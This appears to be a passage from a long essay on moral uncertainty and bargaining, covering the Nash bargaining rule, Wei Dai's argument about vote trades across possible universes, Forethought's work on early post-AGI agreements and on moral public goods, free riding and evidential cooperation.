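Groups have good reasons to ignore unsupported claims about stakes. Such claims are easy to make, and a group that benefited from them would be tempted to exaggerate. Greaves and Ord mention that their approach could also guide a group whose members disagree. If it did, any member could gain influence by reporting higher stakes. Fairness is another reason to ignore these claims. Lockhart defended equal ranges by comparing them to elections, in which every vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels.

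Neither reason applies to one person's moral uncertainty. Heiyau estimates the stakes herself, and no real delegate gains if she gets them wrong. MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Bargaining between groups ignores claimed stakes, but this is therefore poor evidence that an uncertain person should ignore them. If she should, it must be because the stakes are not comparable, or because fanaticism is worse than timidity.

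The comparison is a stronger objection to the bargain between groups. Imagine that insects are sentient, and that a group with 1 per cent of the power wants to prevent their suffering on a thousand planets. The other group wants those planets for decoration. The terms they reach will depend on their relative power, what each can offer and what each would do without a deal. Those terms would be the same if there were a million times as many insects, unless the larger number made the first group willing to give up more. The settlement may be peaceful, and both groups may prefer it to the alternatives, but it leaves out how much suffering is at stake, which matters on almost any moral view that counts insects at all.

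## The scope and timing of a bargain

A party that cares intensely about one question can win a concession on it by giving way on others. A weak group that wants to protect insects on a thousand planets, for example, can offer its rival concessions on whatever else they are negotiating. If they negotiate each question separately, the group has nothing to trade.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this can matter with the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing the one and slightly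 favours supporting the homeless. The scores below list total utilitarianism first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny settles the two questions separately, there is nothing to trade within either, and under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so each theory's expected score is 0. There is a one in four chance that she kills someone and also neglects extinction risk, an outcome both theories rank far below the compromise of letting the two die and reducing the risk. If she settles both questions together, the rule selects this compromise, and each theory scores 9.

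The rule can select the compromise even when Jenny's credences are unequal. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier, it does so whenever her credence in total utilitarianism is between 5 and 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, two separate lotteries weighted by credence would give total utilitarianism an expected score of 6 and common-sense morality −6, and even total utilitarianism, the theory she finds more likely, does better with the compromise.

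The outcome depends on how much is at stake in one of Jenny's choices compared with the other, according to each theory, and not on the scale of the theory's scores. The Nash rule can therefore take account of differences in stakes within a theory, but only if the bargain covers more than one question.

### How much to settle at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small-world description of a decision leaves out the agent's other choices, while the grandest description includes everything she will ever decide. Nobody can use the grandest description in practice, so a workable theory has to give much the same advice when the agent considers a few choices at a time as when she considers them all, and the Nash rule fails to do this.

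They think MEC avoids the problem as long as the two questions are independent under each theory. If Jenny's two scales are already comparable, then under MEC she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, whether she considers the questions together or separately. But this depends on fixing the exchange rate between the theories in advance. If she instead rescales the theories within each choice to have equal ranges, each choice is a tie, and she is back to tossing coins.

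The moral parliament could likewise make narrow decisions one at a time, which can leave every theory worse off, or hold a single lifelong negotiation, which would be too complex to work through. Newberry and Ord fall back on common sense to set the scope, and would convene the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite answer, decisionism, on which an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as a single choice, and only the compromise is permissible. Almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so decisionism does not require one.

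This works well when Jenny can see both choices coming. Suppose instead that she decides whether to kill, and a year later unexpectedly inherits the $1 million. She could first decide only about the people in danger, and later only about the money, so the coin tosses return. She could perhaps have adopted a general policy in advance, as people do, such as never killing and giving any spare money to reduce extinction risk. But the more general the policies she can decide on, the closer decisionism comes to the lifelong plan it was meant to avoid. Decisionism also gives different advice to two people with the same credences and future choices if one is better at planning. That may be acceptable in a theory meant for people with limited foresight.

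### Tom and Eve

A lifelong plan also has to cover what the agent would do if the world turned out to be different. In 2014, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that bargaining over such possibilities leads to a disturbing conclusion.

Physicists once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate in 2014 was a limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagines two people before this change of view. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think the limit is equally likely to be 10¹²⁰ operations or a number too large for anyone to write out in digits. They agree that if the limit is 10¹²⁰, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is the larger number, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

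Eve is happy with the deal because she expects to be richer. Tom loses $450,000 on average, but he is happy with it too, because much more is at stake for him in the large universe and he wants extra money there to improve the chance of a good future. By his own values, he gains as long as a dollar in the large universe is worth more than ten times as much to him as a dollar in the small one.

Dai then replaces Tom and Eve with delegates in one person's moral parliament. Delegates who care about astronomical stakes would trade votes in the small universe for votes in the large one. The universe now appears to be small, so the other delegates should control the parliament. The person should therefore stop caring about the vast future that even 10¹²⁰ operations would allow.

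The Nash rule supports an extreme version of this. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 1 per cent in egoism, and each theory starts with that share of her influence in both universes. If the large universe is big enough, the utilitarian delegates will trade all their influence in the small universe for the egoists' 1 per cent in the large one. If the agent then learns that her universe is small, she would have to live entirely as an egoist. A theory with nearly all the credence can therefore be swamped in one universe because it has so much more at stake in another.

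The argument has four premises.

1. Before an agent knows the size of her universe, the delegates can trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another.
2. Every theory expects to gain from such trades, so ruling them out violates the Pareto principle.
3. Even if she never convened a parliament, she should act on the deal its delegates would have made.
4. Her universe turns out to be small.

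If all four are true, she should now give astronomical stakes little or no weight.

### Trading votes across possible worlds

Readers of Dai's argument questioned whether such trades make sense. One pointed out that a person cannot waste seats in an imaginary parliament the way they can waste resources, so the delegates have no need to give seats away for good. They could instead adopt a single goal that depends on what the person later discovers. Another reader answered that the delegates would choose a goal with Dai's trade built into it, because the egoists want the utilitarians to have less power in every case and the utilitarians mind this least in the small universe.

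A third reader doubted that a person could keep the other half of the bargain. If the universe were large, she might have to sacrifice so much for the distant future that she could not work productively for years. The utilitarian delegates would then have had no reason to give up their votes in the small universe, because she could not keep the promise they got in return. This is a good objection to extreme deals, but a person could easily keep a promise like Eve's to hand over $100,000.

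If an even larger universe is possible, the utilitarian delegates also have a reason to trade away their votes in the large universe. Unless the probabilities of ever larger universes fall fast enough, the delegates will keep trading votes away and may never have influence in any universe where the agent could live.

Dai's later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) suggests a reason for utilitarian delegates to keep their votes here. Beings in a much larger universe may be running ours as a simulation, and our descendants could affect that universe, for instance by escaping the simulation. Influence in a small universe might then be worth a great deal to a total utilitarian. Dai presents this as a speculative idea to explore if a total utilitarian rejects the argument about trades.

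### Whether the imagined deal binds

Some readers took the conclusion as a reason to give up the moral parliament. Dai became more sceptical of it too, but defended the second premise. If theories cannot trade, an agent will probably pass up an option that each of her theories considers better, or at least no worse, than the one she chooses. Jenny's coin tosses have this defect, and it is a risk for any approach that ignores gains from trade.

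But the defect is in the agent's plan, by the theories' rankings before she knows the size of the universe. Once she knows that it is small, keeping the deal is worse than breaking it according to total utilitarianism, so keeping it is no longer a Pareto improvement. The second premise therefore gives her a reason to allow trades while she is uncertain, but does not establish that she should honour a trade that never took place.

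People do not normally owe anything under deals they would have made but did not. A homeowner who would have bought fire insurance last year, but was never offered any, does not owe the premium after a year without a fire. The case is less clear for a moral parliament, because all of its deals are imaginary. If an agent should follow a deal that her delegates would make today, she needs some reason to disregard one that they would have made earlier.

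One possible reason is that today's deal is based on everything she now knows. Dai's argument requires her to ignore some of that knowledge, as updateless decision theory recommends. Under this theory, which Dai originated, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in. Dai knew of no specific argument against applying the theory here, but thought it might be wrong and that nobody really knew what it implied for humans.

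An agent who accepts Dai's bargain also has to decide how much knowledge to set aside. Dai's delegates do not know the size of the universe, but they know many other things. Delegates who knew less could have made trades that depended on how many animals exist or whether humans would ever evolve. Each choice of what the delegates know could produce a different deal, and the agent might have to honour trades based on possibilities nobody has taken seriously.

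Another reader thought the deals were unnecessary because ordinary reasoning would already lead a philanthropist who learns that the universe is small to move money away from long-term projects, which now look less valuable. The philanthropist should move some money, but the shift could be slight. A universe that supports 10¹²⁰ operations could still hold an enormous future, so total utilitarianism would continue to favour long-term projects, and its delegates would keep their original share of the votes.

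The third premise is the weakest, but an agent doesn't need it if she convenes her parliament now. Physicists are still uncertain about cosmology, so her delegates can trade today, before she learns the answer. Dai also asked about this version, in which the agent has at least considered and adopted the deal. To escape it, she has to limit what her delegates may negotiate about, which brings back the problem of small worlds.

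In a September 2019 comment reproduced in Ngo (2019), *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the question a central open problem for the moral parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and complained that philosophers had hardly addressed it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's preprint did not seem to address it, nor did the doctoral theses of Andrew Sepielli and William MacAskill. Ord had told Dai that the forthcoming book *Moral Uncertainty* contained nothing particularly relevant.

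Dai added that a version of the problem applies to MEC. Normalisation is one way it could arise. If an agent equalises the theories' ranges across both universes, nearly all of total utilitarianism's range comes from the large one, so the theory has almost no influence on choices in the small one. A fixed exchange rate between the theories avoids this, but total utilitarianism then dominates in both universes.

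One suggestion in reply to Dai was to give all the delegates the same discount rate, so that they cared equally about the distant future. This would remove one difference between Tom and Eve, but not the one that leads them to trade, which is that Tom's stakes grow with the size of the universe and Eve's do not.

### Deals between groups before the outcome is known

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that groups should sometimes make agreements before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI systems. Some valuable agreements about the long-run future may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as a homeowner can only insure a house before lightning strikes it.

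In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good for them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore value the struggle no more than a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

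The surplus from a deal is what remains after each side gets just enough to be indifferent between the deal and the struggle. It shrinks as one side gains an advantage over the other. The last column below shows the division that the Nash rule would select without exponents.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Nash division (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 5,000, 5,000 |
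| 90% | 6,016 | 8,850, 1,150 |
| 95% | 3,688 | 9,375, 625 |
| 99% | 879 | 9,845, 155 |

Suppose the two powers wait, and the odds move to 90 to 10 in favour of one of them. They can still make a deal, but before the odds move, each faces an even chance of getting 8,850 units or 1,150, which is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 3,190. By waiting, each side therefore loses more than a third of what it could have had, even though they never fight. Forethought proves a general version of this result. If both sides' current estimate of the odds already takes account of what they expect to learn, waiting can only reduce the expected surplus.

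The result depends on the two powers having steeply diminishing returns to resources. If their values were linear in resources, an early deal would gain them practically nothing unless it avoided a destructive struggle or produced something both sides wanted.

Groups can also bargain before they know how large the prize will be. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with equal probability. Annie values resources linearly, while Bob values each tenfold increase equally. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's expected amount from 55 units to 66. For Bob, it raises the value of the gamble from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5. As with Tom and Eve, the person with linear values ends up with more if the prize is large and very little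 if it is small.

A third example is even closer to Dai's. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a moral view resembling total utilitarianism is correct, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the view is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is not. This nearly doubles the good that Ava can expect to do, from 545 to about 1,040, and slightly raises Ben's expected holding.

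Even if many people will trade with Ava at fair odds, staking everything on a case with a 10 per cent probability can multiply her resources there by at most ten, however high the moral stakes are. In Dai's example, Tom's large universe had a probability of one half, so at fair odds he could at most have doubled his resources in it. He gave up everything he had in the small universe to increase his wealth in the large one by only a tenth, so a better negotiator would have asked Eve for more.

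Few people would think that groups are bound by deals they would have made but didn't. Once one power has won, the loser cannot claim 5,000 units merely because both sides would once have agreed to share. Forethought compares early deals to the choices that John Harsanyi and John Rawls imagined people making behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. That comparison may help to show that an equal division would be fair, but it does not oblige the winner to honor an agreement that nobody made.

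### Committing too early

The strongest reason to wait is that people may not yet understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could sell claims to distant stars in the same way.

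This worry is especially serious if people's wants become more linear as they grow richer, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in Forethought's earlier essay on compromise. Those linear wants may have little influence on how people bargain while they are poor.

The earlier example of a woman who cares logarithmically about her own spending and linearly about a cause shows how large the effect can be. She would spend her first $1 million on herself and the rest on the cause. Suppose she has $50,000 and owns a claim to a distant galaxy that would do as much for her cause as $1 million. If she expects no other money, she should accept any offer above about $86,000. If she had $10 million instead, she would want at least $1 million for the claim, even though her values are the same. If she expects to become rich anyway, selling at the lower price is a mistake by her own standards, and a buyer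 who understands this better than she does can take advantage of her.

Compromise may therefore be harder than early bargaining suggests. As long as most people seem to have satiable values, a small group with linear values can get distant resources for little in return, as in the Milky Way deal. If the group waits until everyone is rich, many of the sellers may want the galaxies for themselves. This gives the group a reason to bargain early, but the others have a reason to wait, or at least to find out first what they will want.

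Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before entering it, or be limited to staking a tenth of their eventual claim on future resources. Later judges could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties knew at the time. Agreements could also expire. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a fixed end date gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

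With such safeguards, Forethought favours allowing some early deals. It considers power-sharing between states the most promising kind, but also the hardest to bring about. In a reply to the summary of the paper by finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties might leave more open, agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This would protect people who do not yet know what they want, but it would give up some of the certainty that makes an early deal attractive to someone who fears losing everything.

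### Credences that change after a deal

The agent may also change her mind about the moral theories after the bargain is made. Suppose Jenny adopts the compromise and lets the two people die. Before she donates the money, a new argument raises her credence in common-sense morality from 50 to 99 per cent. She has already followed common-sense morality on the question that matters less to total utilitarianism. If she now gives the money to the homeless, she follows it on both questions, and total utilitarianism gets nothing from the compromise. If she keeps to the deal, she spends $1 million in a way she is almost certain is not the best.

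A reader of Dai's argument raised this as a general problem for a moral parliament that decides everything at once, since it has no obvious way to respond when the agent learns more about ethics. The reader tentatively suggested letting the delegates negotiate over plans with a branch for each way the agent's credences might change, weighted by its probability. Jenny's plan could then specify in advance how a new argument would affect the donation. The reader conceded that this would be very messy.

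Changing credences also reveal a difference between theories and groups. Suppose two groups have the scores in Jenny's table and equal power, but power will soon shift to 97 to 3, with each group equally likely to be the stronger. If they bargain now, each gets 9. If they wait, the Nash rule with power as the exponents gives the stronger group 9.4 and the weaker one 1.4, so each group's expected score is only 5.4.

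Suppose that Jenny herself can wait for moral inquiry that will raise her credence in one theory to 97 per cent. If her credences are well calibrated, the inquiry will favour the true theory 97 per cent of the time. The true theory's expected score is then 0.97 × 9.4 + 0.03 × 1.4, or about 9.16, slightly more than the 9 it would get from an immediate deal. An agent can therefore gain by waiting to learn which theory is more likely to be true, even though two groups lose by waiting to learn which of them will be stronger. Arguments for locking in agreements early thus do not carry over directly to moral uncertainty.

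Credences might also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that an agent should give a theory less weight where it cannot apply that theory reliably. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of insulin in a country under blockade or an unconscious patient. A utilitarian theory scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. A second theory, which follows simple rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, scores the insulin at 4 and the patient at 3. The robot starts with 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second.

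The robot has little computing power, so its calculations of consequences are unreliable, but it can still apply the simple rule about saving the patient. Szabo and Modgil therefore raise the second theory's weight to about 87 per cent when scoring the patient and leave it at 40 per cent when scoring the insulin. The insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the patient scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. Under MEC, the robot should now save the patient, even though the insulin scores higher under both theories.

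This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer one option to another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can produce the same violation. They do not regard it as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it does not show that the robot should save the patient. With any single set of credences, the insulin option scores exactly 1 higher. Saving the patient scores higher only because the robot uses different credences for each option. If its calculations are unreliable, it could adjust its estimates of the consequences instead of changing how likely each theory is to be true. Szabo and Modgil's credences vary between actions, not over time, but Jenny could make a similar mistake if she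 judged keeping her deal by her old credences and breaking it by her new ones.

Whether weights should change after a deal also matters for a proposal that combines the two kinds of bargain. OscarD, another commenter on finm's summary, suggests that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligent AI system with an internal moral parliament in which each country has some influence. OscarD thinks moral trade would be easier within one agent than between two rival powers. But the countries would have to decide what the seats represent. The seats should stay fixed if they represent each country's share of power, but the AI system should reassign them as it learns if they represent credence in each country's values. In the second case, a country could lose its influence because the system concluded that the country's values were mistaken.

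## Values that many agents hold weakly

A value can have little weight in a society because only a few people hold it, or because nearly everyone holds it but cares about it only a little. Most of the bargains discussed so far have involved small parties that cared about one thing, and a small party with a linear value usually got little more than its own share if its rivals' values were linear too. A value that everyone holds weakly can get nothing or almost everything, depending on whether people can make a binding agreement.

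### A thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each own one unit of resources. Each agent values a unit of her own consumption at 1 and a unit of some moral good, such as relieving distant poverty, at 0.01, no matter who contributes it. An agent who contributes alone gives up 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody contributes. If all 1,000 units go to the moral good, each agent gives up 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The Nash rule selects this deal if the alternative is that everyone consumes her own unit.

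Now suppose one agent owns 10 of the 1,000 units and cares only about the moral good, while the others care only about their own consumption. She has nothing to offer the others, so the moral good gets only her 10 units, or 1 per cent of the resources.

If she had only 5 units, the moral good would get half as much. In the first case, halving everyone's concern to 0.005 doesn't change the funding, because each agent still gets 5 units of value for each unit she gives. But if their concern falls below 0.001, the joint contribution is worth less to each agent than the unit she gives up, so they go from giving everything to giving nothing. Concentrating ownership can have the same effect. If 50 agents owned everything and valued the moral good at 0.01, each would get back only half a unit of value for every unit they all gave.

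### Moral public goods

A public good is one that people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it, such as street lighting. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Milton Friedman described the idea in 1962, observing that he benefited from poverty relief no matter who paid for it.

Paul Christiano introduced the term "moral public goods" in a blog post of the same name, which describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so she gives nothing. A tax of a dollar on every noble would raise $1,000 for the peasants,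 worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar she pays.

People can support redistribution without giving on their own across a wide range of charitableness, although one reader objected that the range would be narrow. Among the 1,000 agents, anyone who values the moral good at between 0.001 and 1 should support a joint contribution but would not give alone. The ratio between these two thresholds equals the number of contributors, so in a modern state it would be in the millions.

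Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, applies this reasoning to cosmic resources. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves ("self-sims"), which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the paper's name for whatever best satisfies the values they share. Each person values their own self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium. If they all switch from self-sims to consensium, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

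A more detailed model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. If a person spends *x* dollars on basic goods and *y* on self-sims, and everyone together spends *g* on consensium, her score is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

| Who controls the resources | Basic goods | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
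| 10 billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, a dollar of self-sims is worth 0.025 to its buyer and a dollar of consensium almost nothing. With coordination, every other person matches each dollar the buyer gives to consensium, which makes that dollar worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05. Each person's score rises from 260 to 505, so a gain of less than a factor of two is enough to change how almost all the resources are used.

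The switch from self-sims to consensium requires at least 5 billion people, because each person values self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. This is its main argument for spreading power widely.

Funding consensium can produce much larger gains than producing hybrid goods. Two parties with linear values and equal resources can at most double their scores by producing a hybrid, and a hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal for 100 different values. Consensium needs to be only slightly valuable to each person. People must share some values, or there would be no consensium to fund, but they must also differ in others, or they would have no need to trade.

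### Bargaining within agents and between them

The result also depends on how each agent weighs the moral good against her own interests. Suppose she has 99 per cent credence in egoism and 1 per cent in a theory that values only the moral good. If she follows MEC and treats a unit as worth the same on both theories, she has almost exactly the preferences of the 1,000 agents above. If she instead uses an inner parliament that gives the moral theory 1 per cent of her budget, she contributes 0.01 units whatever the others do. If all 1,000 agents do this, they contribute 10 units in total.

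A deal among agents with such parliaments cannot raise this total. If the moral theory owns its hundredth of the budget, it already spends all of it on the moral good and has nothing left to offer egoism. If the theories instead bargain under the Nash rule, starting from no resources, they could agree that every agent will contribute the same fraction. Each unit an agent gives would then do 1,000 times as much for her moral theory, but multiplying all of a theory's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the Nash deal, so the fraction stays at 1 per cent.

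Forethought describes a similar case, in which a person is made up of two sub-agents, one that cares only about private goods and one that cares only about consensus goods. If their values have the same mathematical form, she spends a fixed fraction of her money on each kind of good, so making consensus goods cheaper does not lead her to spend more on them.

| How the value is held | Units for the moral good without a deal between agents | Units with a deal |
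|---|---|---|
| Every agent values it at 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Every agent's inner parliament gives it 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Every agent has 1% credence and follows My Favourite Theory | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with 10 units cares only about it | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the moral theory is like a political party with 1 per cent support in every constituency, which wins no seats.

Suppose that the theories' representatives bargain directly. There are 1,000 egoist representatives, each concerned with one person's consumption, and 1,000 representatives of the moral theory. If each owns a share of resources in proportion to credence, the moral representatives have 10 units between them and cannot trade for more. The Nash rule also gives them 10 if it uses credences as exponents and having no resources as the disagreement point. If each agent instead combines her theories using MEC before bargaining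 with the other agents, the moral good gets 1,000 units.

Every agent gains from that second deal by her own combined standard, but every egoist representative loses everything. A Pareto improvement for a group of agents can therefore be very bad for most of the theories they have credence in. The order matters here because the agents add scores across their theories, while the pooled bargain protects each theory's share. If both stages simply added comparable scores, the total would be the same in either order.

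People's behaviour gives some evidence about which model fits them. Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities are extremely effective rarely give a larger share of their money, which is what the inner parliament would predict. Christiano also doubts that people put a fixed weight on others' welfare, because with a low enough weight they would never donate, and with a higher one they would give up their whole future to make everyone else's life a little better. But hardly anyone today is offered a deal that multiplies their contribution by a billion, so people's current giving may not show how they would respond to one.

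### Spreading power

Giving more people power does not always increase spending on a moral public good. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources and each person's score is √x + 0.01g, where *x* is her own consumption and *g* is the total amount of the moral good. A single ruler consumes 2,500 units and spends the other 7,500 on the moral good, because beyond 2,500 another unit of consumption adds less to her score than another unit of the moral good. If 1,000 people have 10 units each and cannot coordinate, each is so far below 2,500 that she consumes all 10, and the moral good gets nothing. If they can coordinate, it gets almost all 10,000.

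In the cases that Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on the moral good, but spreading power sometimes did. A single ruler can spend more on the moral good than a coordinated population would. This can happen when each person has a fixed private need and cares so little about the moral good that she would meet that need first even with coordination, because a ruler has only one such need to meet. Forethought's argument for spreading power therefore depends on people being able to coordinate and on what they want for themselves.

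### Free riding

Each of the 1,000 agents would like the others to contribute while she keeps her own unit, because that gives her 10.99 instead of the 10 she would get by contributing too. Forethought initially expected superintelligent AI to solve this problem through voluntary contracts, but now thinks the problem is surprisingly hard.

People could use an assurance contract, under which they pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal prevents the deal. If 90 per cent have to sign, each person hopes to be among the 10 per cent who do not. Forethought modelled the 90 per cent version for 1,000 people who value the moral good at 0.01. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect only a third of the time.

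If 100 million people each valued a dollar spent on the good at 0.001 per cent of a dollar spent privately, a successful contract would give each signatory $900 of value for $1. But the contract would have only a 0.001 per cent chance of taking effect, compared with 99 per cent if they valued the good at 0.1 per cent.

These figures assume that everyone behaves alike. In the case with 1,000 people, a lottery could instead choose 900 required signatories in advance. Each would then have a strong reason to sign, because by refusing she would save 1 but lose 9. But the contract would need all 900 signatures, so one eccentric could still block it.

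People might also change their values to avoid contributing. Someone who expects such a contract could modify herself so that she no longer cares about the moral good. The organisers would then have no reason to include her, and she would get what she originally wanted without contributing. Everyone else has the same incentive, so the good might end up with no supporters. The organisers could promise to require a signature from everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might modify themselves before the organisers made that promise.

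Forethought prefers governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for, and opposes dividing power among millions of independent states. The drawback of taxation is that, unlike a voluntary contract, it also takes money from people who do not value the good.

### Rival goods and bad ones

People may agree to fund something good but want it done in their own way. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as consensium. She would rather join a scheme with a billion compatriots than one with 10 billion people worldwide, because the national scheme is worth ten times as much to her. In general, if the wider scheme has n times as many members, people prefer the smaller one when they value its project more than n times as much. Some people may also want the satisfaction of having helped. Forethought counts this as a private good, because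 only those who contribute get it, and other people's contributions do not multiply it.

Solving the free-rider problem within each moral camp can leave everyone worse off if the camps have opposing goals. Suppose the 1,000 agents belong to two camps of 500, and each agent values a unit of their own camp's good at 0.01 and a unit of the other's at −0.01. If one camp coordinates, each member gives up consumption worth 1 and gains 5 from the camp's 500 units, whatever the other camp does. But if both camps coordinate, their goods cancel out, and everyone gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have had from their own consumption. To avoid this, the camps need a further agreement with each other, either to contribute nothing or to fund something that both value, as in Ord's moral trade between supporters of opposing charities.

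Forethought expects such conflicts to be the exception because most people's values are not directly opposed. It is more concerned about what people would agree on. They might choose to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large regions of space as nature preserves, which Forethought would value at zero. Humans might also fund societies of happy human-like minds even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources.

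What people agree on now may be a poor guide to what they would fund. Forethought's earlier essay on compromise points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many different goals, so people can agree about them without sharing any ultimate values. In an April 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill worried that people could spend vast resources on knowledge or survival for its own sake. If only happiness matters in itself, as he tentatively suspects, that would waste most of the potential value.

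A group with shared values may also be easier to threaten, because an extortionist can target something that all its members dislike. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but it could be bad for people who care most about preventing terrible outcomes. MacAskill says extortion is his biggest worry about a future with widely distributed power and trade.

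### Distant reasoners

Forethought also considers a way to fund moral public goods without a government or a contract. It relies on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for Oesterheld's idea that an agent can treat her own choice as evidence of what similar, distant agents will choose. However she spends a dollar, the others probably spend theirs the same way. She values everything they produce if they spend it on consensium, but only what her exact copies produce if they spend it on self-sims.

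This removes the incentive to free-ride, because she cannot expect similar agents to contribute if she does not. It also makes the distribution of power on Earth much less important, since even a world dictator would have counterparts elsewhere. Forethought suggests that each dollar she moves to consensium could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars across all agents who reason as she does.

The correlation between agents can be weak if there are enough of them. Suppose one of the 1,000 agents lives far from the other 999 and cannot communicate with them. Her own contribution is worth 0.01 to her, so she should contribute if doing so raises each of the others' probability of contributing by more than about 10 percentage points. With a million agents, an increase of about 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

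The multiplier is the number of correlated agents who share her consensus values, divided by the number who share her private ones. Nobody else shares her aim if she wants only her own consumption, but similar agents may share it if she wants the universe to contain a particular kind of art. If one in 50 of the correlated agents wants that art and all of them value consensium, the multiplier is only 50, which is too small for someone who values consensium at 0.01.

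DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. That would reduce the multiplier, and Forethought's authors disagree among themselves about how large it is. In the limiting case of Treutlein's model, an agent who is certain that everyone else shares her values and circumstances has nobody to trade with.

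Correlation between opponents could also prevent some of the waste from rival goods. Treutlein notes that an agent who promotes her own particular values gets evidence that others are promoting theirs, so the efforts of both may cancel out. If members of the two camps above reasoned this way and were similar enough, they would keep their units.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the argument makes him more optimistic about the future. He said he would not put much weight on it even if he could find no flaw, because it depends on which decision theory future people accept and what they believe about the cosmos. The argument also depends on how future people combine their own values. An agent whose inner parliament reserves 1 per cent of her budget for the moral good would give 1 per cent even if 10³⁰ others were certain to do the same.

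## Differences between a moral theory and an agent

Each of the 1,000 agents in the last section could take part in two bargains, one among its own moral theories and one with the other agents. Much the same arithmetic applied to both. But a moral theory has no interests and cannot lie, and nobody is worse off merely because a theory loses. Some conclusions about one kind of bargain therefore do not hold for the other.

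### Credence and power

A person's credence in a moral theory should follow the evidence, but a group's power can change for reasons unrelated to whether its values are right. Forethought gives examples of values spreading through force or pressure, including religious conversion by conquest and the adoption of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Democracy was surely an improvement for both countries, but the Allied victory was not a reason to think so.

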